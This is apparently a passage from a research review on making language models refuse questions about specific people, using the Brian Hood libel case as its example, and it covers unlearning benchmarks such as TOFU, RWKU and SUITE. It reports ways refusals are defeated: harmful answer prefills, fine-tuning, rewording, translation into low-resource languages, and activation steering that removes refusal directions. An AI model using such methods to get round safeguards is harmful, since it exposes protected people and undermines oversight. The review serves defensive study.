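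DeRTa's main drawback was over-blocking. On a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python program, the share refused rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 such questions to the training data lowered that share to 18.0%, but the attack success rate rose to 13.2%. The added questions came from the same collection as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on other questions.

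*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages also deepens refusals. Averaged over three models, it suppressed unsafe text at positions 20–100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training on preferred and rejected answers.

Deeper training still has limits. Zhang and colleagues tested a Gemma 2 model that had been given Qi and colleagues' recovery training, and it refused only 47–61% of the time after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions for 50 steps also cut the refusal rate 100 tokens into a harmful answer from 90% to 10%. A company that updates its chatbot regularly could undo a block on Hood this way without noticing.

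Qi and colleagues offer a partial defence that limits how much later fine-tuning can change the first five tokens of an answer. Without this limit, fine-tuning the Llama chat model to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With it, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. The defence protects a refusal at the start of an answer but does not extend it to later parts of the answer.

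A cruder remedy is to make every answer open with a refusal and rely on the model to go on and answer if the request is harmless. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.0% on one set of harmful requests with this method. But refusals rose from 10% to 29% on one set of harmless requests and from 11% to about 24% on another. A company could force the opening only for questions about Hood, but it would first have to detect those questions, including those that refer to Hood indirectly.

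### Checking the answer as the model writes it

Zhang and colleagues check answers for harm without retraining the model. At regular intervals, their software adds the pre-answer marker tokens to the unfinished answer. A simple classifier then reads the activations at those markers and stops the answer if they indicate harm. This stopped close to 100% of harmful answers at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. With the Gemma 2 model, it wrongly stopped less than 2% of harmless answers on each of eight tests. A check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, whereas a separate guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token answer. A few harmful words can still reach the user between checks.

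The classifier learned from thousands of harmful and harmless conversations, so it would not flag an accurate biography of a mayor. A company would have to train a different classifier to detect answers about Hood. This might work well for indirect reference, because Zhang and colleagues found that harm became easier to detect as an answer grew longer, and an answer about an unnamed finance chief also accumulates clues, such as his employer, the bribery case and his later career. But if the false claim comes in the first sentence, the classifier would not have those clues in time to block it.

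### Models that reason before they answer

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the decision to refuse can move away from the answer's first words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a conversation before it replies. Training changed this model's predictions throughout the assessment, most near the point of decision, and hardly at all afterward. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), by contrast, reports that for a model with another kind of safety training, the gap from the base model stayed large throughout both the reasoning and the answer to harmful requests.

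The difference could matter for the list of whistleblowers. If the reasoning mentions Hood, either model could be set to leave him out before it writes the first entry. If the reasoning doesn't mention him, a model like the one in *ShallowDefend* is already set to refuse or comply by the time it reaches his name. The model in *SAVeR$^2$* might still respond to the name, but a large gap shows only that training changed the predictions, not that the model would refuse.

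Reasoning before answering can also move the weak point to the first words of the reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made four reasoning models continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning. The share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 58% to 37% on average. For a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it fell from 95% to 77%. Continuing from a safer model's reasoning raised the least safe model's share from 14% to 51%.

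Peng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models to recover from bad reasoning. When given an unsafe start, the two models gave safe answers about 98–99% of the time, compared with 79–81% after the same training without the bad starts. The smaller model also became more helpful on harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the larger one's outputs stayed about as long as before. When every harmful question in training came with a bad start, the model did worse because it never learned to start well by itself.

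Other results suggest that reasoning makes refusals deeper but not fully reliable. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained smaller models on a stronger model's reasoning about safety rules. When they drew eight answers to each harmful question, many of the questions that had produced an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. The unsafe answers also resembled the base model's behaviour more closely, which suggests that some of that behaviour survived the training. Reasoning can also come too late to prevent a harmful answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes a Qwen3 model that discussed safety in 145 of 384 answers with a harmful start, but 136 of those 145 were still harmful. After further training, it discussed safety in 231 answers, and 196 of them were safe.

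*R-TOFU* (2025) provides the closest evidence on refusals about people. Researchers trained reasoning models to say they did not know facts about invented authors. Models that learned to reason their way to "I don't know" scored an average of 0.60, where higher is better, compared with 0.48 for models that learned a flat refusal in their reasoning. The researchers think the longer reasoning stops a model from reconstructing the forgotten facts indirectly.

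## Tests of refusals taught for particular people

The closest evidence on rewording comes from unlearning studies, in which researchers train a model to stop answering questions about someone, then ask for the same facts in other ways. The people in these tests are celebrities or invented authors, not complainants like Brian Hood. The models are also small, mostly with 3 to 9 billion weights.

### How a model learns to refuse

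The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on questions paired with refusals. In *RWKU*, the test set of famous people, the model itself writes questions about the person, such as which fictional town in Maine appears in many of Stephen King's stories. The researchers pair each question with a reply such as "I don't have that information" and train the model on the pairs. All six sample pairs in the paper mention King by name, so the model may learn little more than to refuse when the name appears.

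Training changes the weights so as to lower a number called the loss. A typical loss for teaching a refusal has two parts:

L = a × (average of −ln p(refusal) over questions about the person) + b × (average of −ln p(usual answer) over other questions)

Here p(refusal) is the probability that the model gives the chosen refusal. −ln p is 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.1 when it is 90%, so lowering the loss makes the refusal more likely. The second part keeps the model answering everything else, and a and b set the balance between the two parts. *RWKU*'s refusal training leaves out the second part. The loss covers only the wordings in the training examples, so it can fall almost to zero while the model still answers a question worded differently.

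Preference training teaches a model to favour one of two answers to the same prompt. In *RWKU*'s version of DPO, a common method, the preferred text is a made-up biography of the person and the rejected text is an accurate one. This would be an unsuitable remedy for libel, because it teaches the model to make false statements about the complainant. A related method, NPO, uses only the rejected text, and gradient ascent makes the accurate text less likely. Neither method gives the model a replacement answer to learn. *RWKU* reports that an NPO-trained model, when asked which school Taylor Swift had attended, replied that Taylor Lautner, not Swift, had gone there.

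Some of the replacements are much worse. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, asked retrained models about a widely reported 2007 incident in Britney Spears's life. Models trained with NPO answered with invented sexual scandals, as did models trained with GradDiff, which adds a second part like the one above to gradient ascent. The researchers call such outputs ethically and legally unacceptable, and train their own model to give a readable refusal.

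### TOFU and RWKU

TOFU, which Maini and colleagues published in 2024, contains 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on the answers, then train it to forget some of the authors and test whether it can still answer questions about them. They also test it on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, to see whether it has lost anything else. Because the authors don't exist, researchers know exactly which text about them the model was trained on. A real person's story may appear in hundreds of differently worded news articles, which probably makes it harder to remove.

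Many of TOFU's questions can be answered with yes or no. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Has Takashi Nakamura received international recognition for his works?" A model that has forgotten everything about Nakamura would still be right half the time by guessing. Rewording makes this flaw worse, because a model that guessed afresh on each of ten rewordings would almost certainly be right at least once.

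*RWKU* (2024) avoids invented people. Its researchers chose 200 of the most viewed famous people on Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write questions about them. They kept only the questions that Llama 3 8B could answer before unlearning. The set has 3,268 sentences with a blank to fill in, 2,879 plain questions and 6,984 questions that use one of nine tricks:

| Trick | Example |
|---|---|
| Lead-in | The user remarks that *Misery* and *The Shining* have the same author and asks who it is |
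| Encouraging ending | A question about King's pseudonym ends with "The answer is:" |
| Role-play | A self-described fan of horror asks which book made King famous |
| Multiple choice | The question comes with a list of possible answers |
| Reversed question | "Who is the great-granddaughter of Conrad Hilton?" (Paris Hilton) |
| Alias or description | A question about the pen name of "the mastermind behind 'The Stand'" |
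| Background hint | A sentence about King's awards comes before the question |
| Worked example | A question about Mark Cuban with its answer comes before a new one |
| Another language | A question in Spanish asks in which US state King was born |

The next table gives the main results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 people whom the model was made to forget one at a time. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the reply. Low scores are better in the first three columns, and high scores are better in the last, which covers related subjects such as the actors in films of King's novels.

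| Method | Blanks | Plain questions | Nine tricks | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 85.3 |
| Instruction to behave as if it had never known the person | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 46.5 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 45.6 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 69.9 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 51.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 73.6 |

Refusal training worked fairly well on plain questions, and the tricks recovered only part of what it had suppressed. It did very little to stop the model from completing sentences with a blank. Asked to complete a sentence saying that Mark Cuban was born in a certain Pennsylvania city, the refusal-trained model wrote "Pittsburgh". Over-blocking was also a serious problem, since the model lost nearly half its score on related subjects. A block like this on Hood might also stop answers about Hepburn Shire or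 Australian banknotes.

*RWKU* reports that four of the tricks were effective at bringing out the facts: lead-ins, encouraging endings, multiple choice and reversed questions. This implies that role-play, aliases, hints, worked examples and other languages did less. But the tests of role-play and aliases were weak. In the role-play example, the user only claims to be a fan, and no one writes a scene or takes on a character. The alias questions mix other names with descriptions, so their results can't show which of the two gets past a refusal more often.

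Refusal training can work on one indirect question and fail on another. The refusal-trained model declined to name Conrad Hilton's great-granddaughter, while the model trained with gradient ascent answered "Paris Hilton". But when a user praised the lyrics of "You Oughta Know" and asked who the artist was, the refusal-trained model named Alanis Morissette, whom it was supposed to have forgotten.

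Some of *RWKU*'s questions are faulty. One asks who wrote *Lord of the Flies*, "an early influence on Stephen King", and expects the answer "William Golding". If a model trained to forget King answers correctly, the test counts this as a failure to forget, although the answer reveals almost nothing about King. Errors like this would make the refusals look weaker than they are. It is unclear how common such errors are.

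The results also depend heavily on the model. The same refusal training had almost no effect on Phi-3 Mini, a smaller Microsoft model, whose score on plain questions fell only from 47.4 to 46.6. When the researchers trained Llama to forget between 10 and 50 people at once, gradient ascent began to break the model at 30 people. Refusal training was more stable, which matters to a company with a growing list of complainants.

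### Telling the model to keep quiet

The instruction in the table involves no training. The researchers told Llama to answer as if it had never known about the person, and not to tell anyone that it had unlearned anything. The instruction gave the lowest scores in all three forgetting columns, though it lowered scores on related subjects about as much as refusal training did. It was much less effective in Phi-3, where the score on plain questions fell only from 47.4 to 34.6.

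Chen, Mendes and colleagues published an earlier test of this approach, PrivQA, in 2023. They instructed models to protect certain groups of people or kinds of personal information, and measured what the models withheld and what they still answered. Models protected information better when they repeatedly checked their own answers, but users could get around the protections with simple tricks in text or images.

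More recent work uses *RWKU*'s attacks to look for the same weakness. *CAP* (2026) reports that both a method based on examples in the prompt and methods that change the weights forget less reliably under these attacks. Its own method, which writes a new instruction for each question instead of reusing a fixed one, gave more stable results. This makes sense for indirect reference, since an instruction written for one question can take account of how that question describes the person, although the system still has to recognise who is being described.

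### What a low score can hide

*RWKU* also tested for surviving knowledge by having each model predict passages about the person and measuring its error, which should rise if the facts are gone. The average error was 226.7 before unlearning and 222.7 after refusal training. By this measure, refusal training left the model's knowledge intact and only stopped it from answering direct questions. NPO raised the error to 278.9, so it changed more than the model's willingness to answer.

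*RWKU* and TOFU both use ROUGE, which measures how many words two texts share. It is a poor choice for this subject because it can score a libel higher than a true statement. The version in *RWKU* finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference answer. If the reference is "Brian Hood reported the bribery", the false answer "Brian Hood committed the bribery" shares four of its five words in order and scores 0.8. The true answer "The bribery was reported by Brian Hood" shares only two in order and scores 0.4.

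Singh and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a language model that judges whether an answer is correct. Six people checked 360 of its verdicts and mostly agreed with them. The researchers also had three other models rewrite each question. They then asked each rewritten question again after three permitted questions with answers, which makes a model more likely to keep answering. They count a fact as forgotten only if none of these prompts gets the model to state it. The table shows how these changes affected the results for Phi-3 Mini after it had been trained to forget ten of *RWKU*'s celebrities.

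| Method | Leak rate with the original question | Leak rate if any attempt counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 78.6% |
| Gradient ascent (a mild version) | 40.5% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 28.2% | 42.0% |
| NPO | 24.4% | 50.4% |
| GradDiff | 0.0% | 22.1% |

GradDiff looked perfect when questions used the original wording, but the model's answers revealed more than a fifth of the facts under at least one other wording. This is probably the clearest evidence that a refusal about real people can pass an ordinary test and still fail when the question is reworded.

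Some of the increase comes from the number of attempts. With nine rewordings, each asked with and without the permitted questions, a fact gets 18 chances to leak. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 17% of the facts would leak at least once. The share of facts that leak in at least one attempt is therefore a good measure of whether a determined user can recover something, but it overstates how often ordinary users will see it. Hood might care more about ordinary users, since the harm to his reputation depended on how many people read the false story.

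### JensUn

Singh and colleagues' own training method, JensUn, teaches the model to answer "No idea". It keeps the two-part loss but replaces −ln p with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q with their average M:

JSD = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

KL is the divergence used earlier to compare chat and base models. For questions about the person, P is the model's prediction, and Q assigns probability 1 to the next word of "No idea". For other questions, Q is the original model's prediction.

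The new loss helps most in the early steps of training. The model starts out identical to the original, so the second part of the loss has no effect at first, and only the refusal part changes the weights. If the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.1%, the older loss pushes on the model's output with a strength of 2.0 and the new one with 0.007, according to the researchers' formulas. The gentler start gives the second part time to protect the model's other answers. In their experiments, the older loss removed nearly all the chosen facts but noticeably damaged the model's general writing, while JensUn did not noticeably damage it.

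The researchers first tested JensUn on 100 facts about five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials. Before training, a 3-billion-weight Llama model gave 76% of the facts in answer to at least one of many rewordings of the question. Afterwards it gave none, and its accuracy on related events fell from 60.1% to 56.0%. These facts are less prominent than the celebrity facts in *RWKU*. On average, the model gave each token of the correct answer a probability of about 17%, compared with 59% for a sample of the celebrity facts. In this respect they are probably closer to the facts a model has learned about an Australian mayor.

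Famous people were harder to make a model forget. After Phi-3 was trained to forget ten celebrities, it still revealed the fact under at least one wording for 6.1% of the plain questions and 16.3% of the fill-in-the-blank questions. With 20 celebrities and the same settings, the rates rose to 16.9% and 20.4%. Over-blocking was also considerable. With ten celebrities, accuracy on plain questions about related subjects fell from 60.8% to 42.4%.

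The researchers also checked how often the model wrongly refused permitted questions, but only for the historical events. They asked 400 questions about related events in ten wordings each. Of the 4,000 replies, 3.4% resembled a refusal and 0.8% were broken text that repeated words from the refusal, for a combined failure rate of 4.2%. The rate was 0.5% for questions about other space missions and 9.0% for topics close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. The model failed on about 12% of the questions in at least one wording. All 400 questions had been used in the training that protects permitted answers, so the model might fail more often on new ones.

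Unlike most of the older methods, JensUn also held up well when the researchers trained the model further. Training on 200 unrelated general-knowledge questions raised GradDiff's leak rate for the historical facts from 2% to 51%, but JensUn's only from 0% to 3%. Further training on related permitted questions raised JensUn's rate to 23%, or to only 3% if the original unlearning had run for twice as long. A company that regularly updates its chatbot would need this durability.

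### Questions that leave out the name

Peleg and colleagues built a test set called SUITE that distinguishes naming a topic from describing it. It has 25 facts on each of four topics: the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each fact has a direct question that names the topic, a reversed question whose answer is the topic, and an indirect question that only describes the topic. One indirect question asks how many seconds into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred. Each question has 15 rewordings, and a fact counts as leaked if the model reveals it in response to any of them.

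In one experiment, researchers trained a Llama model to forget the Challenger disaster using only questions that named it. A company would be doing something similar if all its refusal examples contained Hood's name.

| Method | Leak rate when the question names the topic | Leak rate when it names or describes the topic | Leak rate for reversed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 100% |
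| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% |

RMU, which scrambles the model's activations when it processes the forbidden topic, behaved much like a text filter here. It was triggered by every capitalized "Challenger" but not by lowercase "challenger", and it had little effect when the question described the disaster. Models trained with JensUn or its successor JensUn++ leaked nothing in response to descriptions, although their training had included none. A refusal taught by name can therefore carry over to indirect reference, contrary to what research on the reversal curse might suggest. But the Challenger disaster is very famous, and a model may connect "the disaster of January 1986" with it far more easily than it connects "the mayor of Hepburn Shire" with Hood.

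The wider coverage came with worse answers to other questions. Before training, the model correctly answered 44% of questions about the shuttle that had nothing to do with the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. After training with either JensUn or JensUn++, it answered none correctly. Several methods also failed on unrelated uses of the word "Challenger", which resembles the problem of namesakes. Asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word, every retrained model except the JensUn++ one gave a wrong or meaningless answer.

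Better training examples fixed much of this. The researchers added reversed questions to the refusals, along with permitted questions about the shuttle, similar events and other things called Challenger. They also added questions with the same form as the forbidden ones, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. With these examples, JensUn++ leaked nothing under any of the three kinds of question and still answered 36% of the questions about the shuttle. RMU did not improve. For Hood, the equivalent would be examples in which the model refuses questions about the false bribery story but still answers questions about his time as mayor and about other people called Brian Hood.

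JensUn++ also uses the recovery training described in the previous section, in which some refusals come after part of the forbidden answer. Without these late refusals, the leak rate for Challenger rose from 0% to 48%, even though the training loss had fallen below one millionth, low enough to suggest that the model had learned its refusals perfectly.

The researchers then had the Llama model forget all four topics one after another. They also tried French and Spanish questions, role-play and other tricks that the training had not included.

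| Method | Leak rate under any wording | Leak rate with the extra tricks | Meaningless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 96% | 0.4% |
| GradDiff | 38% | 40% | 84.1% |
| NPO | 29% | 29% | 25.3% |
| JensUn | 14% | 16% | 77.2% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 3% | 0.0% |

The extra tricks added almost nothing once the test included many rewordings, reversed questions and descriptions. The figures are averages over the four topics. With JensUn++, 3 of the 25 facts about Spears (12%) still leaked, but none did on the other three topics, including Jobs's illness. These are the best results so far for refusals about real people, though they cover only one subject in each person's life.

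The last column shows a weakness in the original JensUn. Its answers often began with the "No" of "No idea" but continued with something else, such as "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani" in answer to the question about Spears. JensUn++ avoids this by using the response the model already gives to questions about things that don't exist, such as the currency of the invented country of Thalvoria. For Llama, the refusal became "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."

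### Distinguishable Deletion

Methods that remove knowledge from a model tend to produce nonsense, but training it only to refuse leaves the knowledge in place. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to combine the strengths of both approaches. They train the model to no longer have a confident answer to forbidden questions, then use that lack of confidence as the signal to refuse.

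Their measure is called energy. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score z, and the energy (in its simplest form) is

E = −ln(sum of e^z over all tokens)

If three tokens have scores of 8, 1 and 0, the energy is about −8, and one token is much more likely than the others. If the scores are 1, 1 and 0, the energy is about −1.9. Training raises the energy for the facts to be forgotten and keeps it low for the rest. The system refuses to answer a question if the energy is above a threshold.

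The system doesn't have to find a name in the question, which should help with misspellings and descriptions. If the model recalls nothing about "Brain Hodd", the energy is high and the system refuses. Little is lost, because the model had no reliable answer to give. But if a description leads the model to recall a fact that training missed, the energy may be low enough for it to answer. Energy is also an imperfect measure of confidence. Adding 5 to every score lowers the energy by 5 but doesn't change the probabilities, so the model's answers stay the same.

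Yang and colleagues report average improvements over earlier methods of about 25% for Llama models and 33% for Qwen models across TOFU and two other test sets, one on hazardous knowledge and one on news articles and books. The results are encouraging for invented authors, but the method still needs to be tested on questions that describe real people without naming them.

### Whether the test sets measure progress

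Thaker and colleagues argued in a position paper that unlearning test sets are weak measures of progress. According to Singh and colleagues' summary of the paper's evidence, small changes to the questions in TOFU and in a test about Harry Potter brought back answers that models had apparently forgotten. Sometimes rewording a question or changing one multiple-choice option was enough. A method can therefore rise in the rankings by fitting the test's style of question.

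Singh and colleagues accept the criticism and respond with stricter tests. They place permitted questions before the forbidden one, a practice that comes from Thaker and colleagues. Peleg and colleagues also use stricter tests and argue that the choice of training examples matters at least as much as the method, since most methods improved when the examples clearly marked what to forget and what to keep. The results for Challenger support this argument, except for those with RMU.

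These replies answer much of the criticism, but not all. Singh and colleagues tested only single questions, so a user who builds up context over several turns might have more success getting answers. The samples are also small. A model that leaks none of 25 facts could still have a true leak rate as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. The scores also don't account for the information a refusal can itself reveal about what a company removed, as Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) show in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*.

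A more basic problem for libel is that these tests measure whether the model still gives the true answer, so a false one usually counts as successful forgetting. The invented scandals about Spears, for example, did not count as leaks. But Hood and Schrems complained about false answers. A model could score 0% on all of these tests and still say that Hood went to prison. To test a refusal for someone in his position, researchers would have to count false statements about him, or about anyone the model names in his place, as failures.

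## Refusals in other languages

Translating a question about Brian Hood into Russian can get it past a block. The model may not connect "Брайан Худ" with the mayor it learned about from English news, in which case it usually reveals little about him, as with a misspelling it doesn't recognise. If the model does make the connection, it may still answer because all its refusal examples were in English, or a guard model trained on English may miss that the question concerns a blocked person. The model can then reveal everything the company wanted to block.

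### Knowing a fact without being able to say it

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on refusals about people. The researchers translated TOFU, the set of questions about 200 invented authors, from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on the answers in one or more languages, then trained each model to refuse questions about two of the invented authors.

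The researchers trained the refusals with DPO, using the true answer as the rejected response and a phrase such as "I'm not familiar with that topic" as the preferred one. They drew these phrases from a pool of 100 in the training language. For every question about a blocked author, they mixed in ten about the other authors. They ran the Qwen experiments five times, each with a new random choice of blocked authors, and the Gemma experiments once.

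To score the answers in all five languages, they used a model that estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither:

S = ½ × (P(answer implies reference) + P(reference implies answer)) × (1 − P(contradiction)) × (1 − P(neither))

Unlike ROUGE, S is low for a false answer that shares most of its words with the true one. If the scoring model assigns a 90% probability to contradiction and 5% to implication, S is below 0.01. Human annotators agreed with the model's verdicts 89% of the time on average. As in the earlier tests, a false answer counts as successful forgetting.

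Qwen had trouble using facts in a language other than the one it had learned them in. When it had learned about the authors only in English, it scored 93 out of 100 on English questions and 10–15 on questions in the other languages. Much of this gap came from difficulty expressing the answer in the language of the question. When the researchers added an instruction to reply in English, the score rose by 61 points for German questions and by 27–30 points for Chinese, Russian and Turkish ones. In those cases the model had understood who the question was about and could recall the fact.

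A tester who asks about Hood in German and gets a wrong answer might wrongly conclude that German questions are safe, when a user who adds "answer in English" to the same question might get the whole story. This matters for anyone known mainly through one country's press, so a test of translated questions should include versions that ask for the answer in the language of that press.

### Refusals taught in one language

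Xiang and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen model on the facts in all five languages, so that it could answer nearly every question in each. A low score therefore can't simply reflect ignorance, which makes it easier to see how far a refusal carries over. The table shows the scores for the blocked authors after refusal training. High scores mean that the model still gave the facts.

| Language of the refusal examples | English questions | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
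|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
| English | 7 | 50 | 43 | 78 | 92 |
| German | 56 | 11 | 64 | 76 | 92 |
| Turkish | 63 | 65 | 5 | 86 | 95 |
| Russian | 82 | 82 | 81 | 12 | 93 |
| Chinese | 84 | 82 | 79 | 79 | 10 |
| English, German and Turkish | 1 | 1 | 3 | 34 | 42 |
| English, Chinese and Russian | 1 | 11 | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| All five | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A refusal taught only in English worked well in English, cut the German and Turkish scores by about half, and barely affected Chinese. These figures are fairly rough because each run blocked only two authors. For example, the 95% interval for the effect of English refusals on German questions is plus or minus 14 points.

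Xiang and colleagues conclude that refusals carry over best between languages that share both a family and a script. In this model, script seems to matter more. English refusals lowered the score far more in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, than in Russian, which is distantly related to English but uses a different alphabet. This may be because a German or Turkish question can keep an author's name as it is in English, while Russian and Chinese normally respell it. The experiment can't separate the effect of spelling from that of other differences between the languages.

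Refusals carried over best from English, which lowered scores in the other languages by 30 points on average. Chinese lowered them by only 14, less than German or Turkish. These results only partly support the researchers' suggestion that refusals carry over best from languages that are common in a model's original training text, such as English and Chinese.

A company that trains on refusal examples in only three languages should probably choose languages with different scripts. Examples in English, Chinese and Russian brought the German and Turkish scores down to 11 and 17, although the training included neither language. With examples in English, German and Turkish, the Russian and Chinese scores remained much higher. Over-blocking was slight in all cases. Scores for questions about the other authors fell by at most 5 points, though those authors also appeared in the training that protects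 permitted answers.

### Facts learned in one language or in several

The table may overstate the problem for someone like Hood, because the model it describes had learned every fact in all five languages. Gemma was much better than Qwen at using facts in a language it had not learned them in, so the effect of English refusals is visible in Gemma even when it had seen the facts only in English.

| Language of the question | Facts learned in English only: before and after English refusals | Facts learned in all five languages: before and after English refusals |
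|---|---|---|
| English | 97 → 3 | 92 → 0 |
| German | 86 → 13 | 97 → 27 |
| Turkish | 31 → 2 | 82 → 6 |
| Russian | 47 → 7 | 97 → 58 |
| Chinese | 12 → 8 | 90 → 79 |

When Gemma had learned the facts only from English text, English refusal examples removed most of its ability to give them in German, Turkish and Russian. When it had also learned them from Russian text, it kept more than half of its Russian score. These are single runs, but the difference is large and suggests that refusal examples should be in the same languages as the press coverage of the person.

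Hood's story appeared mostly in English, so a refusal trained on English examples might work reasonably well for him in other languages. Max Schrems, whose complaint concerned his date of birth, is an Austrian covered widely in both the German and the English press. A refusal taught only in English would probably leave intact much of what the model had learned about him from German articles. Real coverage is messier than the data in this experiment, though. The models learned about the authors in a short round of fine-tuning, and facts from a model's original training may respond differently.

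### How easily the refusals come undone

Xiang and colleagues compared each model's activations before and after refusal training. The activations changed little in the early and middle layers but diverged sharply in the late ones, where the model prepares its reply. This suggests that the training mostly suppressed the answer and left the model's knowledge intact.

To test this, the researchers trained another copy of the model to refuse questions about a different set of authors. For each layer, they took the difference between its activations and those of the model without refusals, and scaled it to a direction g of length 1. They then subtracted this direction from the activations h of the model that refused to discuss the original two authors:

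h′ = h − α × (length of h) × g

They did this in three neighbouring layers, with α set to 0.5 for English and Chinese questions and 0.8 for other languages, which makes the change at least half as large as the activation. This recovered about 50% of the lost score in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Changes of the same size in random directions recovered much less.

The researchers derived g entirely from English questions about other people, so the method needed no information about the blocked authors. It still partly restored answers in all the other languages, especially Chinese. The researchers chose the strength that recovered the most answers, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to what a first attempt would achieve. Users of a commercial chatbot can't change its activations, so the risk applies to models that anyone can download. In those models, a single direction could weaken a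 whole list of name-triggered refusals at once.

### A shared direction and uneven refusals

Refusals of harmful requests also share a direction across languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages, then used the method of Arditi and colleagues to calculate a refusal direction for each of the 14 languages.

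When researchers removed the English refusal direction, models answered far more harmful requests in every language. Directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked just as well. Removing any one of them from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 2 9B made the model answer around 90% or more of the harmful requests in nearly all the languages. Adding a direction reduced the share answered to near 0% in most languages. The directions for different languages also pointed almost the same way.

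Translation clearly affects refusals, which it should not do if every language uses the same mechanism equally well. In 2023, Yong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues showed that harmful requests in other languages, especially less-used ones, could get past refusals that held in English. The table gives more recent figures from Wang and colleagues for the share of 572 harmful requests that each model answered when its activations were left unaltered.

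| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Refusals failed by far the most often in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers but little text online. Llama also answered a quarter or more of the requests in Japanese and Korean, which have much more text online. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. The researchers translated the answers back into English before a classifier judged them, so the figures count attempts to comply, some of which may have been useless to the person asking.

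Wang and colleagues explain the unevenness by how clearly a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each request, a is its average distance from the others in its own group and b its average distance from the other group:

s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The score is close to 1 when the groups are far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. In Llama it averaged 0.50 for English but only 0.22–0.32 for German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. The refusal direction is the same across languages, but a translated request may not lie far enough along it to trigger a refusal. The description of Hood in the earlier two-number example did not trigger a refusal for the same reason.

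This explanation is only partly convincing. Llama's silhouette score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), yet it answered 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% of those in German. The researchers say the harmful requests in Yoruba formed a compact group, which raises the score even when that group lies close to the harmless one. So the score can't be used to predict in which languages a model will answer harmful requests.

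A second experiment supports the explanation better. Wang and colleagues took the average difference between the harmful requests a model had answered and those it had refused. Adding this difference to the refused requests made the model answer 20–70% of them, and subtracting it from the answered ones made the model refuse nearly all of them. The answered requests had therefore come close to being refused. Yoruba may be a harder case, because Gemma still answered 28% of the harmful requests in that language with the English refusal direction added.

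Xiang and colleagues' results are consistent with this for refusals about people. A single direction taken from English questions could undo refusals in five languages, which suggests that the languages share a final step. But teaching the model to refuse in English hardly affected its answers to Chinese questions when it had also learned the facts in Chinese. The link from the person to the refusal was again the weak part, perhaps because a respelled name identifies the person less clearly.

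### Guard models trained on English

A guard model can fail in another language even when the main model would handle that language well. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) compares two guards on questions about TOFU's invented authors. Both guards decide whether to refuse a question before the main model answers it.

The simpler guard is a linear classifier. It turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and multiplies those numbers by learned weights to decide whether the question concerns a blocked author. It was trained on English questions labelled as blocked or permitted.

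ICCU, Pan and Wang's own system, works in two stages and requires no training of the main model:

1. When a request for a block arrives, ICCU sorts the questions to be blocked into groups with similar embeddings. It stores the centre of each group.
2. A language model reads examples from each group and writes a short rule describing what they have in common. The company can then delete the original questions.
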